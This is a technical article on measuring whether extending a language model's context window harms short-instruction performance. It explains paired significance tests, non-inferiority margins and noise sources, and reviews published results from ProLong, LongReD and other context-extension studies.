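Take two invented extended models, A and B, that both pass 417 prompts:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Lost | 30 | 70 |
| Gained | 14 | 54 |
| Flips, share of 541 | 8.1% | 22.9% |
| Change in score | −3.0 points | −3.0 points |
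| p | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 95% interval for the change | −5.3 to −0.6 | −7.0 to +1.1 |

Both models drop by the same amount, but the drop is significant only for model A. Getting 16 more losses than wins is unusual in 44 coin tosses (model A) but fairly ordinary in 124 (model B).

The interval shows how large the true change could plausibly be. If n is the number of prompts, d = (c − b)/n the change in score and f = (b + c)/n the share of flips, then the 95 percent interval is

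d ± 1.96 × √((f − d²)/n).

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired interval whenever two models answer the same questions. A tester who has only the two totals must treat them as if they came from different sets of prompts. The interval is then −7.8 to +1.9 for both models, and even model A's loss no longer looks significant.

Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version that tests only for a loss. This halves p, to 0.01 for model A and 0.09 for model B. The one-sided version is reasonable for a regression test, as long as the tester chooses it before seeing which model did better.

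#### How common flips are

It is normal for many answers to flip when the score changes only a little. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, rounded the weights of several chat models in six ways and found that scores moved by at most about 2 points, while up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 such comparisons from public records. The median comparison had flips on 12 percent of questions and a 2.2-point change in score. The score was unchanged in 145 comparisons, but some answers had still flipped in 128 of them.

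Damage to a model can repair almost as many answers as it breaks. Dutta and colleagues explain why, using multiple-choice questions. A model tends to be less sure of its wrong answers than its right ones, so a small disturbance changes the wrong ones more often, and some of them become correct.

They treat a high flip rate as a sign of damage in itself, partly because their models with many flips also did worse on MT-Bench. Kübler and colleagues disagree, since flips also occur when only the hardware changes. They tested two 8-bit variants of the Llama model on six benchmarks. One flipped 8.7 percent of the answers and showed no loss, while the other flipped 9.0 percent and clearly got worse. Kübler and colleagues have the better argument about how to decide whether a model got worse, because a flip rate counts gains and losses alike. The flip rate is still worth reporting for users who have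 built something around particular prompts, since each lost prompt used to work.

Most of this evidence comes from models with rounded weights. Context extension probably causes more flips, because it changes the position settings and then trains the weights on billions of tokens. If so, an extended model's test results will typically look more like model B's than model A's.

### Noise from sampling, judges and training

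#### Sampling

Many services run models at a temperature above zero, so the same prompt can pass once and fail the next time. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each. On a small set of competition maths problems, where each answer is worth about three points, scores varied by up to 15 points between runs. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), the best of 12 models beat the second-best in only 88 percent of head-to-head runs.

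Miller recommends collecting several answers to each prompt and averaging them. If the prompts range evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per prompt cut the variance of a model's score by a third, and four cut it by half. Collecting more answers can't cut the variance by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which prompts are in the test.

Ten answers to each of 541 prompts are not 5,410 independent results. Suppose the tester runs models A and the original ten times at temperature zero and gets the same answers each time. The 30 losses and 14 gains become 300 and 140, and McNemar's test would report an absurdly small p although the tester has learned nothing new. Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test for repeated answers:

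1. Average each model's results on each prompt.
2. Subtract one model's average from the other's, which gives one difference per prompt.
3. Flip the sign of each difference at random and compute the mean. Repeat this many thousands of times.
4. Count how often the random mean shows a loss at least as large as the real one. That share is p.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero merely to reduce noise, because it changes the model's behaviour and can make prompts look more different than they are. At temperature zero, a prompt whose pass rate would otherwise fall from 95 to 55 percent will usually pass both times, while one whose pass rate would fall from 55 to 45 percent can go from passing to failing.

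Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,000 hard multiple-choice questions, with ten answers to each. A single run at temperature zero missed 42 percent of the questions whose pass rate had reliably changed, and 25 percent of the flips it showed were on questions without a reliable change. The 42 percent is probably too high, because Cacioli counts a difference of at least two right answers out of ten as a reliable change. A question that both models get right half the time would show such a difference by chance in about half of all comparisons.

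#### Judges

A model used as a judge can give different grades to the same answer. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had three models grade the same MT-Bench material three times each, and the most consistent, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3 percent of cases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models grade answers to 29 questions 50 times, and 44.7 percent of the variance in the grades came from the judges' inconsistency.

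If a judge is as inconsistent as those two, averaging four gradings of each answer reduces the judge's share of the variance from 45 to 17 percent. LongAlign graded each answer twice, and the gap of 0.26 between its four ways of training the model may be partly judge noise.

The permutation test works on grades from 1 to 10, but McNemar's test needs passes and fails. Converting grades to passes and fails with a cut-off discards information. Kübler and colleagues tried both approaches on a benchmark with continuous scores. For a copy of the Llama model with weights rounded to 8 bits, the permutation test gave p = 0.0014 and the cut-off gave p = 0.047.

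#### The training seed

Two training runs with the same recipe don't produce the same model. The random seed sets the order of the training examples and, in some methods, the starting values of the new weights. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model to reason in Greek three times and changed nothing but the seed:

| Seed | Average score | Answers without the requested final line |
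|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 3% |

The second column of results matters most for short instructions. One run in three produced a model that ignored the requested format four times in ten, and a tester who saw only that run could have blamed the training data. The researchers had spent weeks comparing training sets whose effects were all smaller than the 7.7-point spread between seeds.

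McNemar's test can't reveal this problem, because it compares two finished models. That is enough for a company deciding whether to release one particular extended model, such as the one trained with seed 43, because the company only needs to know whether that model is worse, whatever the reason. But a researcher who wants to show that a method of extension harms instruction following needs several training runs per method. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate that, with this much variation between runs, detecting a 6.3-point effect takes about 11 runs of each method, and a 3.2-point effect about 40. The estimate is rough, since three runs are too few to measure the true spread well.

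Forty repeats of ProLong's training would take 576,000 GPU hours. Repeating only the instruction tuning takes much less compute, and models mostly learn behaviors such as following a requested format during that stage. Three or four tuning runs from the same extended base model would at least expose a recipe that fails one time in three. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found that the random seed of a tuning run affects both the model's overall scores and its answers to individual questions. It also cites a survey of 85 language-processing papers, which found that more than half may have misused seeds and 24 used a single fixed seed.

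### No significant drop is not the same as no drop

Model B's drop on IFEval has a p-value of 0.18, but the interval runs to −7.0 points, so the test hasn't ruled out a loss of one prompt in fifteen. The developer could still write that the extended model shows "no significant drop", which many readers would take to mean that the model is as good as before.

The test was too weak to detect the loss reliably. If the true loss were 3 points, a test with 541 prompts would find a significant loss only about 30% of the time at model B's flip rate, and about two-thirds of the time at model A's. A developer could even avoid finding a significant loss by testing on fewer prompts, because hardly any loss is significant on 50 prompts.

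#### The non-inferiority test

Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to show that a new drug is not meaningfully worse than the standard one. Their solution is to reverse the burden of proof. The tester first sets a non-inferiority margin m, the largest loss that is acceptable. The starting assumption is then that the extended model has lost at least that much:

- H₀: extended − original ≤ −m
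- H₁: extended − original > −m

The tester rejects H₀ only if the whole interval for the change lies above −m. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses the 95 percent interval, which allows a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly accepting a model whose loss equals the margin. Singh uses the 90 percent interval, which allows a 5 percent chance.

Suppose the tester set a generous margin of 6 points in advance and uses the 95 percent interval. Model A has a significant loss but passes, because its interval stops at −5.3, within the margin. Model B fails because its interval reaches −7.0, even though its loss is not significant. With a margin of 2 points, both models fail.

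*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used 542 coding tasks, almost the size of IFEval, to test whether models with weights rounded to about 4 bits stayed within 3 points of the top version of the same model. The 3B model passed easily, with p below 0.001. The 1.5B and 7B models had p-values of 0.051, just over the usual limit, so the test did not show that they were within the margin. It would be wrong to widen the margin to 3.1 points after seeing these results, even though the change looks harmless.

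Few developers use this test. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none gave a numerical margin in advance.

#### How many prompts it takes

The flip rate and the margin together determine the size of the test. If the true loss is zero and the tester wants an 80 percent chance of passing, with a one-sided error of 5 percent, the number of prompts is

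n = f × ((1.645 + 0.842)/m)².

| Margin | Model A's flip rate (8.1%) | Model B's flip rate (22.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 560 | 1,570 |
| 2 points | 1,260 | 3,540 |
| 1 point | 5,030 | 14,170 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. IFEval's 541 prompts are not quite enough for a 3-point margin, even at the lower flip rate. IFEval comparisons in Singh's records typically have fewer flips than model A had, but even so, a 2-point margin requires about 800 prompts.

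These numbers are minimums because they assume that the extended model has lost nothing. If it has really lost 1 point and the margin is 2, only 1 point separates it from the margin, so the test needs about as many prompts as for a 1-point margin. Singh uses the formula to show equivalence, which means ruling out a gain as well as a loss. An 80 percent chance of passing both tests at once takes about 39 percent more prompts than the figures above, which are for the one-sided test.

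The tester can easily add prompts when a program checks the answers, but a paired prompt set has fewer independent prompts than its total suggests. If each of 541 instructions appears in six versions with different added text, the set has 3,246 prompts, but a model that does poorly on one version of an instruction will probably do poorly on the others. Miller found that ignoring such groups made the standard error on one reading test a third of what it should have been. The simplest solution is to average the six results for each instruction and treat the average as one result.

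Kübler and colleagues suggest the opposite approach, removing prompts whose answers never flip. They ran the Llama model ten times on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and found that its answers to 5,604 of them never changed. The remaining questions included 86 percent of the flips between the original and the 4-bit copy. This works well for comparing many rounded copies of one model, but it is riskier for context extension, where a model might start to fail on easy requests that the original always passed.

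### Setting the margin

The margin depends on how much harm a failure does, so a statistical formula can't set it. Someone who asks for five cat names and also gets an explanation loses a few seconds, but an order may fail if a program that needs a bare list gets an extra sentence. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses a margin of 2 points but advises a smaller one where a wrong action has serious consequences. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing the margin on something concrete, such as a service agreement, a budget or a known level of noise, instead of picking a round number.

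In an invented example, a company handles 100,000 short requests a day, and each additional failure costs it 50 cents in support and repeated requests. Its product team estimates that a longer window is worth $1,000 a day. The extension pays for itself if it causes fewer than 2,000 extra failures a day, or 2 percent of requests, so the margin should be no larger than 2 percentage points. If each failure cost $5, the margin would shrink to 0.2 points. The test would then need about 126,000 prompts at model A's flip rate, and the company would do better to keep the original model for short requests.

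A product with different kinds of users may need more than one margin. The company might accept a 3-point loss on word limits in casual chat but only a half-point loss on output that other software reads. It has to write these margins down before anyone sees the scores. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) allows a tester to derive a margin from data, but only from a part of the data that the test doesn't use.

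### Several benchmarks at once

Testing on several benchmarks makes a false alarm more likely. If a tester runs five benchmarks and the extended model is exactly as good as the original on all of them, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" difference at the 5 percent level is about 23 percent. The Holm correction guards against this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. Model A's p of 0.02 becomes 0.11 if IFEval is one of five benchmarks and has the smallest p-value. If instruction following is the main concern, the tester should name IFEval as the main test beforehand and leave it out of the correction.

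Averaging has the opposite problem, because it can hide a large drop. Wang and colleagues' extended 8B model lost 11.5 points on IFEval but only 1.4 points on the five-benchmark average. Pooling all the questions hides the loss even more. The five benchmarks have 20,282 questions in the version Kübler and colleagues used, so the IFEval loss lowers the pooled score by only 0.3 points.

Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine benchmarks:

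- **Pooled test.** Add up all the losses and gains and run McNemar's test once. This works best when the model got slightly worse at everything.
- **Max drop test.** Compute (b − c)/√(b + c) for each benchmark and take the largest value. Then toss simulated coins for all the benchmarks many times and count how often the largest value is as high by chance. This works best when a single skill has collapsed.
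- **Fisher's method.** Combine the p-values of the separate benchmarks into one. In their simulations, it came between the other two in both situations.

Of the three tests, the max drop test is the most suitable for a regression on short instructions. In the formula above, model A scores 2.41 and model B scores 1.44, and the number of questions in the other benchmarks does not lower either score.

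Even a single benchmark's overall score can hide a loss in one subject. Cacioli compared two Llama models and found that the newer one scored 1.6 points higher overall, with gains in economics, law and psychology, but did worse in physics. The newer model has a context window of 128K tokens instead of 8K, but Meta also changed many other things, so the physics loss is not evidence that extending the window does harm.

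### Using the same test set again and again

Developers usually run IFEval on an extended model several times, adjusting the data mix between runs. Each choice favours variants that happen to do well on those 541 prompts, so after enough rounds the score is higher than the model would get on new prompts of the same kind.

Choosing the best of several variants can inflate the reported score by chance. Suppose a team trains ten equally good variants, and any two of them differ by as many flips as model A and the original. The best of the ten will score about 1.3 points above their average by chance, or about 2.2 points above it at model B's flip rate. A team that reports the best variant's IFEval score could therefore unintentionally make a real 2-point regression look like a tie.

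The team can avoid this by tuning on one set of prompts and keeping another for a single final test. Writing new prompts with the same types of instruction or saving IFBench for the final test is better than splitting IFEval in half, which makes the interval for each half about 40 percent wider. If the model fails the final test, the team can resume tuning but needs fresh prompts for the next one.

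### Reading the lost prompts

Statistics can show that model A lost more prompts than it gained, but finding out what went wrong requires reading the answers. A person can read the answers to 30 lost prompts in about an hour.

The first thing to rule out is a fault in the scoring. Singh rescored a small model's maths solutions, changing only the rule that extracts the final answer, and the score rose from 23.2 to 56.6 percent. A model with an extended context window may, for example, print a leftover end marker that makes every exact comparison fail. That needs a software fix rather than new training data.

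Next, the tester sorts the flips by type of instruction. *Eureka* (2024) reports IFEval results this way for nine models. The strongest models were close to 100 percent on instructions about the language of the answer, but below 80 percent on keywords and length. A small overall drop could therefore come from one group alone. Suppose model A's flips look like this:

| Type of instruction | Lost | Gained |
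|---|---|---|
| Start and end | 10 | 1 |
| Length | 9 | 5 |
| Keywords | 5 | 5 |
| Format | 4 | 2 |
| All others | 2 | 1 |

Most of the net loss is in instructions about how to start and end an answer. The 10 losses and 1 gain have a p of 0.01 on their own, but the Holm correction for five groups raises it to 0.06, so the pattern is a strong hint but not yet proof. The tester can write a hundred new prompts like "End with the words 'See you in June' and nothing else" and run both models on them. If the extended model fails those too, its answers will usually show whether it adds closing remarks, leaves out the required phrase or doesn't stop.

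## Losses from new position settings and training on long text

Once a tester knows that an extended model really is worse at short prompts, the next job is to find the step that did the damage. If the new position settings are to blame, the developer can try a smaller scale factor. If the long training text is to blame, more of the same training will make things worse. To tell these apart, the developer saves the model at three points and runs the same short tests on each:

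1. the untrained checkpoint, with the original weights and the new position settings
2. the long-text checkpoint, after training on mostly long documents
3. the mixed checkpoint, after the same amount of training with more short text mixed in

Any loss in the untrained checkpoint comes from the position settings, because nothing else has changed. If the long-text checkpoint scores higher than the untrained one, training has recovered some of that loss, and if it scores lower, training has caused a further loss. The gap between the long-text and mixed checkpoints shows how much loss the short text prevents.

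Before comparing IFEval scores, the developer should give the original model and all three checkpoints the same instruction tuning. The published traces use capability benchmarks instead of IFEval, so they help locate a loss but can't show how much instruction following is lost with it.

### ProLong's checkpoints

Gao and colleagues published scores for a similar series of steps while developing ProLong. They started from the Llama-3-8B base model, which has an 8K window, and trained it on 5 billion tokens in sequences of 64K.

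| Checkpoint | HellaSwag | MMLU | ARC | WinoGrande | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.1 | 66.5 | 59.4 | 77.1 | 44.7 | 66.0 |
| New positions, no training | 81.5 | 64.7 | 58.1 | 75.5 | 40.1 | 64.0 |
| Trained on a mostly long mixture | 81.0 | 63.1 | 57.8 | 75.1 | 40.6 | 63.5 |
| Trained on ProLong's long and short text | 81.6 | 65.3 | 58.0 | 76.2 | 46.6 | 65.5 |

Changing the RoPE base without any training lowered the model's score by 4.6 points on GSM8K and 1.8 on MMLU. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the model solved about 60 fewer. Even if 15 percent of its GSM8K answers had switched between right and wrong, the 95 percent confidence interval would extend only about 2 points either side, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

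Training on the mostly long mixture, about 70 percent long documents, didn't reverse these losses. The GSM8K score rose by half a point, or about seven problems, well within the noise. The MMLU score fell by another 1.6 points, which is probably a real loss given its 14,042 questions. So the new position settings seem to have caused most of the loss in arithmetic, while the settings and the training contributed about equally to the loss in knowledge.

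That reading depends on the trained model also having the new position settings, which the paper doesn't state directly. Its caption describes changing the base "or" training on the mixture, which could mean two separate experiments. If the trained model had kept the old positions, the two losses would have separate causes, and subtracting one from the other would not make sense. The appendix makes it fairly clear that the trained model has the new settings, because it says experiments use the final recipe's settings unless specified otherwise, and that recipe has a base of 8 million for 64K training. A later comparison in the paper gives the same mixture an average of 64.1 instead of 63.5, so the lower figure may come from a separate run.

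In the last row, the average returns to 65.5 and the GSM8K score is above the original. This row doesn't isolate the effect of adding short text, because Gao and colleagues also changed the long text from a general web mixture to books and code repositories.

They also trained a model on the same data as the last row but kept the original base of 500,000. Its short average was 65.0, against 65.3 with a base of 4 million and 65.5 with 8 million, so after training on a good mixture, the new positions no longer lowered the average on these five tests. On long tasks, the original base averaged only 29.1, against 54.6 with the base of 8 million.

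### How much short text, and which kind

In the perplexity comparison, short-task scores fell steadily as the share of long documents rose, while long-task scores peaked at a 60 percent share. Gao and colleagues used that share for ProLong, leaving 40 percent for short text. A developer whose users mostly send short requests could reasonably train on more short text and accept lower scores on long tasks.

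The choice of short text matters as well. Gao and colleagues kept the 60 percent of books and code fixed and tried four sources for the rest:

| Short text | MMLU | GSM8K | Four multiple-choice tests | All five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 66.5 | 44.7 | 71.3 | 66.0 |
| SlimPajama | 63.0 | 41.9 | 69.7 | 64.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 62.6 | 39.4 | 68.9 | 63.0 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 65.6 | 39.4 | 71.2 | 64.8 |
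| ShortMix | 65.3 | 46.6 | 70.3 | 65.5 |

FineWeb-Edu gave the worst MMLU score, even though its makers selected its web pages for educational value, partly to help with tests like MMLU. With DCLM-Baseline, a large set of filtered web text, multiple-choice scores barely changed, but the GSM8K score fell by 5.3 points. With ShortMix, the team's own blend, multiple-choice scores fell by a point and the GSM8K score rose by 1.9.

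Half of ShortMix is general web text. The other half is equal parts Wikipedia, StackExchange, arXiv papers, mathematical web pages and Tulu-v2, a set of instructions with answers. The mathematical pages probably explain much of the GSM8K result, which suggests that short text mainly protects the skills it covers. If so, a developer who wants to protect instruction following should include instructions in the training mix. Tulu-v2 makes up only about 4 percent of ProLong's training mix in this experiment, and Gao and colleagues didn't test how much it helped.

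The source of the long documents also affects performance on short tasks. With ShortMix held fixed, the short average was 67.5 with arXiv papers, 66.5 with web pages, 65.9 with code repositories and 65.5 with books. The model trained with arXiv papers scored 1.5 points higher than the original on short tasks. Gao and colleagues still chose an equal mix of books and code, which scored 65.5, because it did best on long tasks. Blocking attention between the documents packed into one sequence raised the short average from 64.9 to 65.5.

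#### Starting from a chat model

The final ProLong model started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat model, and a smaller experiment suggests how training on long text affects a model already tuned for chat. After the chat model trained on 5 billion tokens of the same mixture, all five of its scores had moved toward the base model's. Its GSM8K score fell from 68.5 to 57.7, nearly halfway to the base model's 44.7, while its HellaSwag score rose from 78.5 to 80.8, closer to the base model's 82.1.

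Training on long text seems to have undone part of Meta's tuning. The experiment didn't measure instruction following, but models also learn during tuning to stop after five cat names when asked for five, and that ability could fade in the same way. Some of the tuning's effect remained, since starting from the chat model still gave a higher short average than starting from the base model, 67.7 against 65.5.

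#### The dip and the recovery

ProLong's short-task average dropped at the start of training, then gradually recovered over the first 20 billion tokens. It dropped and recovered again when the sequences grew from 64K to 512K tokens and the base from 8 million to 128 million. A developer who tests only once, soon after a length change, could reject a recipe that just needed more training.

### Drift and forgetting

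Dong and colleagues attribute these losses to two processes. One is drift, in which the new position settings change the model's internal vectors and further training does not fully restore them. The other is forgetting, in which training on long text weakens skills the model already had.

They measure drift in two ways. Hidden-state similarity, described earlier, compares the directions of the two models' hidden-state vectors. Attention divergence compares their attention weights. At each position, an attention head assigns the current and earlier tokens weights that add up to 1. If a is the original model's weight on a token and â the extended model's, the divergence is the sum of a × ln(a/â) over those tokens. It is zero when the two models assign identical weights.

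Similarity and divergence both improved with training, but neither recovered fully. The average divergence, in units of 0.00001, fell from 3.51 to 1.51 for a 32K version of Llama-3-8B after a billion tokens of training, and from 6.74 to 1.68 for a 128K version. For Gradient AI's 262K model, similarity to its original rose from 0.76 to 0.91 with training, and divergence fell from 8.75 to 2.50.

To test whether drift affects scores, Dong and colleagues compared 15 extended versions of Llama 3 with their originals on MMLU. The model most similar to its original (similarity 0.946) kept 96.1 percent of the original score, and the least similar (0.856) kept 87.2 percent. Across all 15, the correlation between similarity and the share of the score kept is 0.95. This doesn't prove drift causes the loss, since a drastic change of settings could cause both.

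Eight of those models are useful because they were all trained on 256 million tokens at 32K and differed only in their position settings. The original scored 64.8 on MMLU.

| Position settings | MMLU |
|---|---|
| Base 5 million | 62.2 |
| Base 50 million | 62.0 |
| Base 500 million | 60.9 |
| Base 5 billion | 60.4 |
| Base 50 billion | 59.8 |
| Base 5 × 10²⁰ | 56.5 |
| Interpolation by 4 | 60.9 |
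| Interpolation by 16 | 56.1 |

Extending the context window from 8K to 32K requires a factor of 4. A developer who set the factor to 16, perhaps to leave room for a longer window later, would lose another 4.8 points on short questions to support a length the model hasn't been trained on. The losses in the first few rows are smaller, and a tenfold larger base reduced the score by only 0.2 points.

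#### The first 32 steps

To measure forgetting, Dong and colleagues tracked scores on four short benchmarks while training on long text only. The scores recovered within roughly the first 32 steps, or 65 million tokens, though some fluctuated. The scores then declined slowly for the rest of the run.

This looks like the reverse of ProLong's curve, which fell first and rose later. However, Dong and colleagues' standard run is about a billion tokens, a fortieth of ProLong's, so an early recovery could easily fall between two of ProLong's checkpoints. ProLong's mixture also contained plenty of short text, and its learning rate shrank towards the end of each stage, while Dong and colleagues' run had no short text and a constant learning rate. Qiao and colleagues' perplexity results suggest that a constant rate can make a checkpoint look worse than it would if the rate were lowered at the end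 of training.

The four-benchmark curves also suggest that extending the window in many small stages is risky. Dong and colleagues compared a model that went straight to 32K, at a base of 50 million, with one that stopped at 16K on the way. The two-stage model had twice as much training but scored 60.7 on MMLU, against 62.0 for the direct one. This is only one pair of runs, but it is consistent with the idea that each extra stretch of training only on long text lowers performance on short tasks.

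### Seventeen benchmarks and one average

Dong and colleagues then tested their models on 17 short benchmarks in five groups. They average the scores within each group, then average the five groups. Here are the results for Llama-3-8B, extended from 8K to 32K with a larger base and trained on a billion tokens:

| Training text | General | Coding | Maths | Reading | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
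| None (original model) | 68.18 | 41.20 | 30.12 | 63.78 | 72.54 | 55.16 |
| Long only | 65.39 | 29.32 | 29.50 | 60.98 | 69.83 | 51.00 |
| Long and short | 66.04 | 27.40 | 29.32 | 34.65 | 71.88 | 45.86 |

After long-only training, the average fell by 4.2 points, 2.4 of them from coding. The coding group has two tests. On HumanEval, where the model completes unfinished Python functions, the score fell from 34.75 to 14.02, or from 57 of 164 problems to 23. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the score fell less, from 48.28 to 44.62.

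A model that had forgotten how to program should have lost heavily on both HumanEval and MBPP. The MBPP prompts contained three solved examples and the HumanEval prompts had none, so part of the HumanEval loss may come from how the model handles a request without examples, such as where it stops, rather than from lost knowledge of Python. If so, HumanEval is closer to a test of short instructions than its subject suggests, but confirming this would require reading the failed answers.

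Maths performance barely changed, with GSM8K falling from 50.04 to 49.20. In the ProLong experiments, however, the same base model lost 4.1 points on GSM8K after training on a similar web mixture. The two teams prompted the model differently, and a tester who copied only one team's benchmarks could have drawn quite different conclusions about which skills suffer.

#### Why short text helped in one table and hurt in another

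The third row of the table is strange because Dong and colleagues argue in the same paper that short text reduces forgetting. Their evidence is that scores rose on all four benchmarks they report when they replaced half of the long text with 8K-token pieces: MMLU from 62.0 to 62.5, HumanEval from 14.02 to 16.46, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) from 74.10 to 78.24, and TriviaQA from 70.67 to 72.82.

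The row with the average of 45.86 uses a different mixture, with long documents, 1K-token pieces of higher-quality text and 8K-token pieces in the ratio 4:3:1. The appendix breaks the reading group down by test. The last column is a model trained on the same mixture with LongReD, the team's own repair method:

| Reading test | Original | Long only | Long and short | LongReD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
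| SQuADv2 | 72.06 | 66.56 | 0.89 | 74.18 |
| DROP | 53.18 | 50.52 | 0.17 | 49.10 |
| QuAC | 35.65 | 34.03 | 16.97 | 34.39 |
| TriviaQA | 75.42 | 70.67 | 72.60 | 74.24 |
| BoolQ | 82.60 | 83.12 | 82.60 | 82.29 |

Scores on two tests fell almost to zero and a third fell by half, while the other two hardly changed. The earlier experiment reported none of the three tests with large drops. On the four benchmarks it reported, the second mixture also beat long-only training, or nearly matched the first mixture's gains. If those three tests are left out for every model, the average is 54.4 with short text and 54.2 without. Short text therefore helped slightly on most tests but caused large losses on those three.

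Dong and colleagues don't explain the collapse, but their results offer some clues. They score these tests by counting the words an answer shares with the correct one. A long-winded answer containing the right words would still get some credit, so a score of 0.17 suggests empty or irrelevant output. The LongReD model was trained on the same text and scored 74.18 on SQuADv2, so the text itself is unlikely to have destroyed the ability to read a passage. The difference is that the ordinary run was trained to predict the next word of the short pieces, while LongReD used them only to match the original model.

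Scores on the same three tests also collapsed in the two other mixed runs on Llama 3, one with interpolation and one with a 128K window. They did not collapse in a mixed run on Mistral-7B, which scored 53.92 on SQuADv2, against 55.15 after long-only training. This suggests a fault in how the team prepared the short pieces for Llama 3, such as the markers between documents, though this is a guess. The collapse does not show that short text harms reading. A tester who sees a score fall from 67 to 1 should read twenty of the model's answers before changing the training mix.

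### Repairs and what they cost

Replaying short text, as ProLong does, requires good short text and some luck in choosing it. Dong and colleagues tested three fixes that use the original model or its weights instead.

**Model merging** averages the weights of the original and the extended model.

**Attention-only tuning** trains the attention layers on long text and freezes the other layers. The reasoning is that new positions affect only the attention computation, while much of a model's knowledge is stored in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

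**Distillation** trains one model to imitate another. In LongReD, the extended model imitates its own original on short text while it learns from long text. Each training step combines three parts:

1. On long documents, the model does ordinary next-word training.
2. On pieces of 1,024 tokens, it learns to produce vectors that point the same way as the original model's in six chosen layers. The team picks the layers where attention has diverged most, and includes the last one.
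3. On pieces of 8,192 tokens, it gets position numbers with gaps in them, as if parts of the text stood far apart in a 32K document. It learns to match the original model's final vectors for the same text with normal positions.

The total loss is L_long + α₁ × L_short + α₂ × L_short-to-long, with α₁ = 5 and α₂ = 10 for the 32K model. The last column below is RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as finding planted facts in long inputs:

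| Model (Llama-3-8B at 32K) | Coding | Short average | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.20 | 55.2 | not tested |
| Long-only training | 29.32 | 51.0 | 82.80 |
| Model merging | 35.04 | 53.5 | 83.38 |
| Attention-only tuning | 39.20 | 53.8 | 85.86 |
| LongReD | 39.90 | 54.9 | 84.98 |

LongReD recovered about 93 percent of the lost points and attention-only tuning about 68 percent. Attention-only tuning had the best RULER score and is much simpler than LongReD, since it needs no second model in memory and no choice of layers. A developer with limited time should probably try it first. Merging is even simpler, but it recovered only about half of the coding loss.

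Each of the two distillation parts recovers most of the lost short-task performance on its own. Dong and colleagues write that removing the short-text part "significantly degrades" short-task performance, but the average fell only from 54.9 to 54.3. Removing the part that uses gapped positions lowered it to 54.6. Differences this small could be noise.

These repairs lowered scores on long inputs. Lengthening the pieces from 1,024 tokens to 8,192, the full original window, left short scores about the same but lowered RULER from 84.98 to 75.54. Dong and colleagues found that the model's internal representation of position then had a break at the edge of the original window. Raising α₁ from 5 to 100, which pulls the model more strongly towards the original, lowered RULER by less, to 80.19, but it didn't protect short tasks, whose average fell from 54.9 to 53.2.

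At 128K with the standard settings, short-task scores trade off against long-context scores. Long-only training gave a short-task average of 50.1 and a RULER score of 69.70. One version of LongReD, which concentrates the gapped positions in the middle of the range, reached 54.0 on short tasks but only 64.93 on RULER. A version that spreads them evenly balanced the two better, with 53.9 on short tasks and 68.41 on RULER.

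Extending Mistral-7B's window from 32K to 128K by training only on long text cut its average short-text score from 51.1 to 40.7, a far larger loss than Llama 3's. The evenly spread version of LongReD raised that average to 47.7 and the RULER score from 44.63 to 53.60. The short-text average was still 3.4 points below the original, so even the best repair may not fully reverse a severe loss.

Compute isn't much of an obstacle to using LongReD. On eight GPUs, it took 22.4 hours at 32K, the same as long-only training. At 128K, it took 33.4 hours, compared with 42.8 for long-only training, because it replaces some long sequences with short ones.

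### Extensions that lost little

Several teams have extended a model with hardly any loss, and the details of their tests explain part of the difference.

Wu, Gu and colleagues extended Llama-2-7B from 4K to 8K and 16K tokens in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models from a Distributional Perspective* (2024). For each pair of dimensions in RoPE, they counted how often each rotation angle occurred within the original window. They slowed the pair's rotation only if this kept the distribution of angles closer to the original than leaving the speed unchanged. After training on about half a billion tokens of books, the model averaged 53.70 at 8K and 53.79 at 16K on four multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 53.82 for the original. YaRN scored about half a point below the original, and interpolation to 16K scored 2 points below.

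This is good evidence that gentler position settings reduce the damage, because every method had the same training. But the tests were TruthfulQA, HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, where the model only has to choose an answer. The damage from long-only training in the LongReD experiments would also have looked fairly mild without the coding tests.

Small models can also be misleading because they may score near chance before the extension. The two small models that Liu and colleagues extended lost less than a point on short tasks, but the smaller one had started at 50.9 on WinoGrande, which has two options per question, and 24.8 on GPQA, which has four. Those scores are about what guessing would give, so they had little room to fall. With interpolation or YaRN instead of a larger base, the smaller model gained about 2 points and the larger one lost between 1 and 2, which looks more like noise than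 a pattern.

In *From 128K to 4M*, Xu, Ping and colleagues (2025) extended the context window of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 128K tokens to one, two and four million to create NVIDIA's UltraLong models. They used a scaling method based on YaRN, a billion tokens of further pre-training, and 100,000 short instruction examples.

| Window | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GSM8K | HumanEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
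| 128K (original) | 64.83 | 44.33 | 47.22 | 81.34 | 69.51 | 61.45 |
| 1M | 66.99 | 42.44 | 55.10 | 79.53 | 68.29 | 62.47 |
| 2M | 67.31 | 40.55 | 51.36 | 79.00 | 67.07 | 61.06 |
| 4M | 65.14 | 43.28 | 50.92 | 77.71 | 67.68 | 60.95 |

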